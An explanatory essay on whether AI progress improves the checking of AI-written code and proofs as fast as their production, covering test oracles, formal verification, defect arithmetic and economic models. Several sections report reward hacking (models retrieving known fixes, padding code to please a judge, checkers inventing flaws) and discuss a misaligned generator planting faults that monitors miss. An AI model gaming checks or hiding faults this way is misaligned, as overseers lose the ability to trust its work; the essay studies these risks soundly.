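# Does progress in AI improve the checking of AI work as fast as it improves the work's production?

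## What it means for checking to keep pace

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer programs, mathematical proofs and data analyses. They also check work by writing tests for programs, proving programs correct and reviewing code. Better models do both jobs better, but people disagree about whether checking improves as fast as production. Some engineers expect it to keep up because the same models do both. Others expect it to fall behind because a check needs something independent to check against, and a better model does not supply that by itself. Here, a *generator* is the model or person that produces a piece of work, such as a code change or a proof, and a *checker* is whatever judges it: a set of tests, a proof-checking program, a reviewing model or a human.

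The question matters for AI risk because people who cannot check a system's work have to accept it on appearance. A misaligned system, with aims its developers did not intend, could then pass for a useful one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats this as the central worry about deployment. Few people will want a system that visibly misbehaves, but many will want a misaligned one that behaves well whenever good behaviour is useful. Weak checking also causes problems earlier, during training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. A model can learn to score well on such a check without doing the intended task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are also the same underlying model, and its engineers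 watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own review.

### One small function

Suppose an online shop gives members 10% off any order of $100 or more, and a model writes this function to compute the final price:

```
def final_price(total, member):
    if member and total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The function has a bug. A member who spends exactly $100 pays $100 instead of $90, because the comparison should be "greater than or equal to".

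A *test* runs the function on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. One test might run it on a member's $200 order and expect $180, and the function passes. The $180 is the *test oracle*, the part of a test that specifies the correct output. Inputs are easy to generate, since any program can pick 200 or 7,000 at random, but each input also needs a correct answer to compare against. Barr, Harman and colleagues called this a bottleneck in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs, they wrote, but had paid much less attention to judging the outputs.

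A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do. The shop's sentence about members is an informal one. A formal specification is written in a language that a computer can check. Here it would require that, for every total of zero or more, the result is 0.9 × total if the customer is a member and total ≥ 100, and total otherwise. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a formal specification. No such proof is possible for this function, because it doesn't meet the specification when total is 100.

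A *pull request* is a proposed code change that awaits review before the team merges it. Reviewers, human or AI, attach *review comments* to it, such as "An order of exactly $100 gets no discount, but the rule is $100 or more."

The test, the specification and the comment all stand in for what the shop actually wants. *Ground truth* is a source of the right answer that does not depend on the generator's own beliefs. Barr and colleagues define it as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Even the discount is not quite trivial, because the marketing manager and the accountant may disagree about whether the $100 includes shipping. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) makes the general point that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's.

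### What each tool needs from outside the code

Tests need expected answers. If a model reads the faulty function and writes a test from it, the test will expect $100 for a member's $100 order, and the bug will pass. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, call such an oracle implementation-derived: it catches later changes to the code but not a bug that is already there. They list six other sources an oracle can rest on:

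- a specification
- a separate implementation
- an earlier version of the program
- criteria that a person supplies
- the model's own knowledge
- obvious failures such as crashes

*Fuzzing* uses the last of these. It means feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. It needs no specification, but it would never find the discount bug, because overcharging a customer doesn't crash the program. In just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle's verdict relied on no specification. They discuss what could be cited to defend a verdict, but they did not measure how often each source is wrong.

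A test covers only the inputs someone ran, whereas a proof covers all possible inputs, as *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains. But a proof needs a formal specification first. The proof itself is easy to trust because a *proof checker*, a small program, accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) notes that if a model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

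The specification has no such protection. Suppose the shop's engineers had specified only that the final price never exceeds the total. The faulty function meets that requirement, and so does a function that never gives a discount. Lahiri describes a real case, a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, yet a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Software can find some of these weaknesses by testing a specification against examples. But *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that the routine automatic check on a specification detects errors of syntax and type, not a mismatch with what the user wanted. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is right.

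Unlike a proof checker, a reviewer can in principle notice that the specification itself is wrong. To do so, the reviewer needs to know what the developer meant and how the rest of the system works. Trębacz (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*) said in a talk on the OpenAI reviewer that some of this information is always missing, so the reviewer has to make "calculated guesses". *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a further difficulty by asking what independent evidence remains if one model writes the change and another approves it. If both models read "$100 or more" as "more than $100", the approval provides no evidence that the change is correct. Two systems have *correlated errors* when they are wrong on the same items more often than chance would predict.

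### Four meanings of "as fast"

People who ask whether checking keeps pace may have any of four quantities in mind: accuracy, cost, human hours or escaped defects.

**Accuracy at judging versus producing.** The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. For example, a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more reliably than "What is the capital of France?" *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives this example of a factual gap, and distinguishes such gaps from computational gaps, where finding a solution is harder than confirming it, and aesthetic gaps, where a model recognises quality it cannot match.

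Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare skill at producing work with skill at checking it. If 20% of code changes are defective, a checker that approves everything is right 80% of the time. If the generator improves until only 10% are defective, the same useless checker is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract from a checker's accuracy the score it would get by always giving the more common answer.

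**Resources per checked item.** Formal verification has long been reliable, but it has required impractical amounts of labor. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code as of 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. The resources needed for checking can also fall with little loss of accuracy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined many imperfect AI checkers into one good one, then trained a small model to imitate the combination. The small model kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

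Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. He also cites vendors' figures that show the load on reviewers rising steeply. At Google, the average change takes its author about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it, according to *Beyond Code Generation*. At that rate, 300 changes take about 300 hours of human work, and better automatic checkers reduce that total only if they shorten the time each change takes. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise raise the human cost of verifying it. The model predicts that firms will deploy unverified work rather than slow down.

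An *escaped defect* is a fault that passes every check and reaches users. These defects affect users directly, and their number depends on the generator as much as on the checker.

A single improvement can push these quantities in different directions. Suppose a team's AI reviewer becomes ten times cheaper but no more accurate, so the team can afford to run it on every change instead of one in ten. Fewer defects get through, but people spend more hours reading its warnings.

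### Counting what escapes

The number of escaped defects follows from three quantities:

escaped defects = N × d × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of changes, d is the share that are defective, and r is the checker's *recall*, the share of real defects that it catches. The formula counts one defect per faulty change. The reading load depends also on the false alarm rate, f, which is the share of clean changes that draw a warning:

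warnings = N × [d × r + (1 − d) × f]

The checker's *precision* is the share of its warnings that point to real defects.

If 20 of 100 changes are defective, a checker with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate catches 12 of the defective changes and misses 8. It also flags 8 of the 80 clean changes, so people read 20 warnings, and 60% of them are real.

Now suppose the generator improves so that only 10% of its changes are defective, and the team uses it to make 300 changes instead of 100. Of these, 30 would be defective. With recall still at 60%, the checker would miss 12 of them. To keep the number of missed defects at 8, it would have to catch 22 of the 30, a recall of about 73%.

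| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 300 |
| Defective changes | 20 | 30 |
| Recall | 60% | 73% |
| Defects caught | 12 | 22 |
| Defects escaped | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms (10% of clean changes) | 8 | 27 |
| Warnings to read | 20 | 49 |
| Precision | 60% | 45% |

Both tools have improved, but people have more than twice as many warnings to read, most of them false, because the checker wrongly flags 10% of the 270 clean changes. That rate would have to fall to about 5.4% to bring precision back to 60%. Volume matters more here than the quality of the generator. If the team had stayed at 100 changes, the better generator alone would have cut escapes to 4 and warnings to 15.

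Whether checking has kept pace in this example depends on the measure. The number of escaped defects has stayed the same, and the number per change has fallen by two thirds, which is good for anyone who wants more software of a given quality. But the people who read the warnings are worse off.

Developers' patience also affects recall. Because developers bypass a noisy tool, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision. They judge a warning by its expected value: the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of verifying it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. Without the false-alarm term, a warning at 60% precision is worth verifying if the defect would cost at least 1.7 times as much as the verification. At 45% precision, the defect has to cost at least 2.2 times as much. Evidence attached to a warning lowers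 the cost of verifying it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude 5.5 models as reviewers, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a code change showed a concrete input and its output, or a command and its result.

The formula treats recall as a fixed property of the checker, but recall also depends on how subtle the errors are. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, observe that when a generator is right 99% of the time, its remaining errors are likely to be very subtle, and catching them may take a much stronger checker. A better generator can therefore lower both d and r.

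Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody has a list of all the defects. The testing profession's nearest equivalent is what the ISTQB glossary calls the defect detection percentage, which divides the number of defects found at one stage of testing by the number found at that stage or by any means afterwards. It leaves out defects that nobody ever finds, so it tends to overstate recall. "Caught" also needs a definition, because a reviewer can name a defect and still accept the work. In the Claude 5.5 study, the Haiku model on its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

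A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches defects the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 60% of defects and their misses are independent, together they would catch 84%, and about 3 of the original 20 defects would escape. If they miss exactly the same defects, 8 would still escape.

### Two opposite uses of "verification gap"

In the trade press, a "verification gap" is a shortfall in checking. Sonar (2026), a company that sells code-review tools, used the phrase to describe its survey of more than 1,100 developers, in which 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. In much of the research literature, by contrast, a wide gap is good news, because it means that a model judges better than it produces and can use its judgment to improve its output.

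Researchers also define the generation-verification gap differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems. A single attempt is right on 60 problems on average, and at least one of the ten is right on 90. A checker picks one attempt per problem, and its pick is right on 80. Song and colleagues define the gap as the checker's improvement over a single attempt, which is 20 points here. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as the share of problems where the model produced a correct answer but the checker didn't pick one, which is 10 points. If a better checker picks correctly on 85 problems, the gap grows to 25 points by Song's definition and shrinks to 5 by Saad-Falcon's.

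In one post, Trębacz and colleagues use the word both for code output outpacing human oversight and for the advantage a reviewing model has over a generating one. Both can be true at once, since a model may be much better at judging code than at writing it while half the developers who use it do not always check what it writes.

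## The case that better models lift checking as much as writing

People who expect checking to keep pace with production argue that judging work is often easier than producing it, that the same models do both jobs, that refuting a bad code change takes less work than writing a good one, and that a model's mistakes do no harm where a proof checker can reject them. These four arguments depend on different premises, so one can fail while the rest hold.

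### Checking is often easier than doing

A sudoku takes a long time to solve, because the solver has to try many candidates against many constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid in moments. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives this as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. Another is Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although a layperson can quickly tell whether the website works. (The layperson would not notice that it leaks private messages, so the example covers only the visible part of the job.)

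Wei also lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

Preparation can make more tasks easy to check. Reading code to see whether it is right is tedious, but a person with a thorough set of tests can check any number of attempts quickly. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, works this way, as does an answer key for a mathematics competition. Someone has to prepare the check once, and it then works on every submission, however capable the model producing the work becomes.

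From this Wei derives "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five conditions make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

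A model learns most when it gets many rounds of feedback and each round carries a lot of information. Google's AlphaEvolve improves solutions by guessing and checking. One problem it has worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, meets all five conditions.

Strictly, the law is about production, since it predicts that models will improve fastest at work people can already check. This still helps the optimistic case, because the biggest gains in output should come where the checks are good. It helps less if the skills a model learns on checkable tasks carry over to tasks without a good check.

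Alperen Keles, who writes about software testing, objects that training may never teach models to do some easily verified tasks. Anyone can multiply a proposed list of prime factors and compare the result with the original number, but the comparison doesn't show how close a wrong list is to the right one, so a model has little to learn from. Wei's fifth condition arguably excludes this case already. Checking factors is also far easier than finding them, so the example doesn't show checking falling behind production.

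There is some direct evidence that checking is easier for language models than writing. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, had three models judge each step of their own solutions. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But a model that approved every step would have judged correctly exactly the share it had got right, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

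The argument holds only if the answer key or the tests come from somewhere other than the generator. Kim notes in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without the key, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as working it out. A model can write its own tests, but Keles considers them meaningless until a person confirms that they match the intent. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that would accept every valid solution to a task and reject invalid ones. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to accepting valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones. Many of their checkers were too strict, and the models' own trials often failed to reveal this because the trial solutions shared the checker's mistaken assumptions.

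### Leike's argument about evaluating research

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, applied the same idea to AI safety research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that if evaluation is easier than generation, people can let AI systems produce alignment research and spend their own time evaluating it. The idea also underlies recursive reward modeling, a training method in which AI assistants help people evaluate the output of similarly capable AI systems. Because evaluation is the easier job, the assisted people should keep their advantage as the tasks get harder.

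Leike draws support from five areas, including computer science, where most experts believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers spend a fraction of the time judging their staff's work that the staff spend doing it.

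The fifth area is academic research, which is closest to the case Leike cares about. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while reviewing it takes 12, with four reviews of three hours each. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision because they share a blind spot.

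Leike acknowledges that the principle has exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Food supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim, because buyers would need a laboratory to check. Leike also grants that success in other fields does not prove that alignment research is easy to evaluate. But if it is hard to evaluate, that is a problem for purely human research too, because a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else.

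By January 2026 Leike had become more optimistic about alignment in general. But Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", such as automated alignment research, even though scalable oversight research at Anthropic had focused on such tasks for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have reliable labels don't benefit from more reasoning. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, and many current methods would work differently if they couldn't. Leike's argument would fail if good alignment research turned out to be hard to distinguish from research that only looks good.

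### One model, two jobs

The simplest reason to expect checking to improve in parallel with production is that the same underlying model can do both. Trębacz and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the Codex code reviewer, make this argument about their generator and reviewer: "we expect their raw intelligence to increase in parallel over time." A model that understands a program better should be better both at changing it and at finding faults in a change. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, extends this to all knowledge work. He predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new.

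*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how skill at writing proofs and skill at checking them can improve each other. The researchers trained a checker to predict a proof's score and list its flaws, using proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. But the checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to judge whether the listed flaws were real.

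They then trained a generator to write proofs that the checker would score highly. As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to spot. To keep up, the researchers ran the checker many times on each new proof, kept the objections that repeated reviews confirmed, and trained the checker further on the results. In the last two rounds this process replaced human scoring entirely, and its labels matched expert judgment well in spot checks.

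The final model wrote and checked its own proofs. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the proofs, so the score does not depend on the model's own checking.

But learning to write proofs did not automatically teach the models to check them. Shao and colleagues observe that models trained only to reach correct final answers often declare flawed proofs valid. Even their own generator, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to call the proof correct when the separate checker could easily find flaws. They fixed this by basing part of the generator's reward on how accurately it assessed its own work. The cycle also began with scores given by mathematicians rather than by the model.

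Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then measured how well each could judge another model's solutions. For the smallest model, training to solve raised judging accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7. The researchers conclude that improving generation does not improve checking correspondingly. The largest model fits that conclusion less well, because it gained 4.4 points from training to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from training to judge. All three models are tiny by current standards, so the largest one's result matters more for predicting what larger models do.

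The link was stronger in the other direction. When Chen and colleagues trained models only to judge, the models solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a related benefit for a generator that practises revising its work with a checker's feedback, which also gets better at first attempts made without the checker. AI companies therefore have a reason to train checking skill even if all they want is better output.

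For checking to improve as fast as production, gains in general ability must carry over to checking, either on their own or through deliberate training. The checker must also not share the generator's mistakes. A reader commenting on Leike's 2026 post doubts that automated research would meet this second condition. The reader argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model or a few closely related ones would lose that protection.

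### A few probes against a broad search

A model needs to find only one failure to show that a code change is wrong, while writing a correct change may require it to explore many designs and get every part right. For example, a single member order of exactly $100 is enough to show that the shop's discount function from the previous section is wrong, though no single order could show that it is right.

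Trębacz and colleagues describe generation as a "broad search" and refutation as targeted guesses and checks. Their reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used. But when they reduced the reviewer's budget, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) compares solving with checking on 181 mathematics problems. GPT-4o did equally well whether it solved the problems itself or checked a much smaller model's answers, but it used an average of 483 tokens (word fragments) per prompt as a solver and 193 as a checker. The comparison appears to leave out the tokens that the smaller model used to write its 64 attempts at each problem, so checking reduced token use by GPT-4o, the more expensive model, but may not have reduced the total.

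This argument is stronger for rejecting bad work than for approving good work. A checker needs only one test that exposes a fault to show that a change is faulty. If ten tests find nothing, the change may be sound or the checker may have looked in the wrong places, and finding out which can take a search as broad as the generator's.

The checker also has to recognise a failure. A crash is obvious, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the signals that automated tools rely on. A reviewer who does not know the shop's discount rule could run the $100 order and see nothing wrong.

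Leike warns that work built to deceive an evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. He gives the example of a malicious system that plants a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who didn't know this was possible would read the training code and miss the flaw. People who suspect that code is dangerous can't simply run it to see what happens, and they might find it easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find the flaw. The argument that a few easy, well-chosen probes are enough to check work fails if those probes miss the important defects, and a misaligned system would have a reason to produce defects that they miss.

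### Where a proof checker can reject mistakes

Unlike the other arguments, this one doesn't need a capable and honest checking model, because a proof checker does the checking. The model that writes the proof can be careless or even malicious. Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past such a program. A better proof-writing model just gets more valid proofs accepted.

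In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (December 2025), Kleppmann predicts that software engineers will commonly use mathematical proofs to check their code. For most systems, he argues, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of bugs. AI makes proofs much cheaper. It also produces a great deal of code that people would otherwise have to review, and Kleppmann points out that careful review by hand uses up much of the time AI saves. With a proof, people could stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces.

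The prediction has largely come true. By November 2026, Keles considered it hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. People can trust the result without reading those lines if the checker is sound and the theorem is stated correctly.

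Soundness is the easier of these two conditions to meet. Programmers have written several independent versions of the core program that checks proofs in Lean, the language of the Fermat proof. Disagreements between two versions expose bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a Lean presentation (2026).

Stating the right theorem is harder for software than for mathematics. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it says, but no single line states what a payment system should do. Kleppmann concedes that as proofs become automatic, the challenge will move to the specification, and people will still need expertise and careful thought to know whether a proof covers the properties they care about. He still considers this progress, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could also help translate between ordinary and formal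 language, and he thinks the risk of losing subtleties is manageable.

Keles is less confident about that translation. Wherever a person's description is imprecise, the system has to guess what they meant, and if the guess is wrong, even a perfect prover will prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, modeling and the choice of assumptions. They work at Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in such expertise. Their example is an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Using a couple of short prompts, Cherny had a Claude model formalize a software kit and got 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this excellent bug-finding but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof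 covers only the specification and the model of the software that someone chose to write down.

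## The case that writing outruns checking

A better model can write more and check more, but it doesn't show developers what their users want or give experts more time. People who expect checking to fall behind start from these two limits. They also dispute the premise that checking work is easier than producing it.

### Proxies for what people want

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, says that coding models can now write complex solutions easily and that reliably checking those solutions has become the harder problem. The team uses checkers to score a model's attempts during training, and it argues that every checker is only a proxy for what the user wants. Users often can't state everything they expect until a bad result shows them what they left out. For example, the owner of the online shop may not think to exclude gift cards from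 the discount until a member buys one at 10% off.

The team judges checkers by three properties. *Scalability* means that a checker can deliver judgments cheaply in the numbers that training requires. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the checker covers. *Robustness* is whether its judgments hold up on unusual inputs and against a generator that is learning to get past it. Most existing checkers, the team argues, have only two of the three:

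| Checker | Strengths | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Scalable, fairly robust | Cover a thin layer of what the user wants |
| AI judges | Scalable, faithful | An improving generator learns to exploit them |
| Human experts | Faithful, robust | Too few and too slow for training |

This is a generalization from experience, not a proof that no checker can have all three properties. One of the team's experiments comes close to a counterexample. The team used a model to label 535,737 rounds of conversation between Alibaba's senior engineers and a coding assistant by whether the engineer's reply showed approval or rejection. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% positive. A model trained with these labels solved 28.1% of the tasks on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for one trained on the conversations without them. Such feedback is plentiful,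 and it comes from the people who know what they wanted. But users can reject only the faults they notice, and only after they have received the faulty work.

The paper claims that proxies for quality get worse as models train against them, because the models learn to exploit them (reward hacking). The team saw this with an AI judge that scored web pages from their source code and screenshots. The generator learned to write longer and longer code because length raised its score. A replacement judge that opened each page in a browser and tried its buttons and forms did not reward length this way. The team concludes that no fixed checker stays useful as the generator improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checkers.

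### What rebuilding achieved

The Qwen Team tested this approach on software problems taken from public code repositories. The tests checked only the finished code, so a model could pass by finding the original programmers' fix instead of working one out. The team had removed later changes from each repository's history and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. The model still retrieved solution material in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for attempts overall.

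The team then added a monitor that recorded the commands the model ran, the files it opened and the sites it visited. The monitor penalized attempts that matched a list of suspicious patterns. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent read a sample of attempts, looked for new tricks and added them to the list. The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Solutions that passed the tests are labeled "hacked" if they triggered the monitor and "clean" if they didn't.

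| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked solutions | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All solutions that passed | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer problems cleanly.

These figures support "keep rebuilding" more than "cannot keep up". A targeted repair nearly eliminated the known tricks, and the model got better at the real task. The main weakness is that the monitor used to train the model was also used to classify solutions as clean. If the model learned a trick the monitor missed, solutions using it would count as clean, so the true rate of hacking could be higher than 0.56%. The comparison also tests only the monitor, although the paper's introduction partly credits a separate judge of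 test quality.

Rebuilding can also go wrong. The team used an AI evaluator for large programs written from scratch. At first, it would read code without running it, repair programs before grading them, or dismiss failing tests. Three revisions of its instructions raised its accuracy at picking the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fourth revision added more detailed rules, and accuracy fell to 59.6%.

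### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the computer-science examples behind the idea that checking is easier are a selected sample. They come from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they are little evidence about other problems.

Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

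*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result from halting to almost everything people want to know about a program's behavior. It covers every property that some programs have and others lack, such as computing a discount correctly, so long as the property concerns what a program does and not how its code looks. If a checker could determine whether any program computes the discount correctly, we could use it to find out whether any program P halts. We would write a new program that first runs P and then computes the discount correctly, and give it to the checker. The new program produces the right discount only if P halts, so the checker's answer would tell us whether P halts, which no procedure can determine for every P.

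The theorem supports only part of the Qwen Team's view, though the team cites it as independent support. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that works on many programs and gives no verdict on the rest. The shop's discount function, for instance, has no loops, so a tool can examine every path through it. The theorem also applies equally to code from weak and strong generators, so it gives no reason to expect checking to fall further behind as models improve.

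Several replies to Wentworth's post object to the halting example on the grounds that a customer who receives a program too tangled to judge can send it back and ask for a simpler one. One commenter compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Confirming that a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough would take very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, many websites let users write in a simple formatting language instead of raw HTML, because it is much easier to make sure that the result is harmless.

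A generator can also supply evidence along with its work. Another commenter gives the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying, but confirming that a given large number is semiprime may require factoring it, which is very hard. The difficulty largely disappears if whoever made the number also provides the two primes. Similarly, a program is much easier to check if it comes with a formal proof. Better generators should be able to supply more of this evidence, which is a reason for optimism about checking.

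*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific papers. An author organizes an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it, so making a paper slightly easier to check saves effort for each of those readers.

### When a generator hides its faults

Sending work back helps only if the customer can tell that something may be wrong with it. An AI can write a program that looks simple but contains a fault it put where nobody would look.

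Suppose a set of tests catches 90% of the faults that programmers introduce by accident. That figure depends on where accidental faults occur. Testers know that programmers often make mistakes at boundaries, so they test boundary values. A generator that hides faults can use the same knowledge to choose from the 10% that the tests miss. The same tests might then catch almost none of its faults. Accidental faults also tend to show up in ordinary use, while a hidden one can stay inactive until a rare input triggers it. A checker's record on accidental faults is therefore poor evidence of how well it would catch hidden ones.

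One commenter on Wentworth's post attributes most of the difficulty to the fact that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything. But the commenter points out that a correct claim about a fault is usually easy to check. If someone says a program has a security hole, they can prove it by breaking in. People could therefore use AI systems to search for faults and check only what the systems report. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write malicious code that appears innocent, and judged that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

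Another reader replies that confirming reported faults never establishes that the code does what its owner wants. The absence of known examples of faults too well hidden for people to recognize is also weak evidence that such faults are rare, because people would rarely notice them. The first commenter responds that researchers can check whether some faults take an hour to recognize, others ten and others a hundred, and whether people can deliberately create harder ones.

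How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed fault could do. The first commenter argues that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, not certainty. That may be enough when a single fault does little harm and developers can retrain a system they catch, but not when one missed fault could be catastrophic. Disagreement on this point has large consequences for AI safety. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that differing views on how easy it is to check solutions explain most of the difference between Wentworth's expectations about AI and those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

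### Cheap computing and scarce experts

The economic argument doesn't require checking to be harder than production. It requires only that the cost of checking falls more slowly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, gives each task two costs. In simplified form:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

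Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. They can afford to verify the work when verification costs less than their verification budget, the most they would pay to make sure the work is safe. The time it takes to learn the result also matters, because an expert who approves a piece of work remains responsible until then. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost of verification because experts can often predict an outcome without waiting for it.

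| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, but it doesn't make them affordable to verify. The model's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that firms can cheaply automate minus the share they can afford to verify. This gap can be zero even when many tasks are in the runaway risk zone, meaning they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Suppose half of all tasks are cheap to automate and half are affordable to verify. The gap is zero, but if only half of the automatable tasks are also verifiable, a quarter of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone.

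The model also predicts that experience will decline. People learn to check work partly by doing that work themselves, so automating junior jobs removes the training that produces future experts. If routine work were the only source of experience and half of it disappeared, the stock of experience would eventually halve. At a constant wage, each check would then cost twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. This supports the claim that AI is automating junior jobs, but it doesn't show that fewer people can check AI's work.

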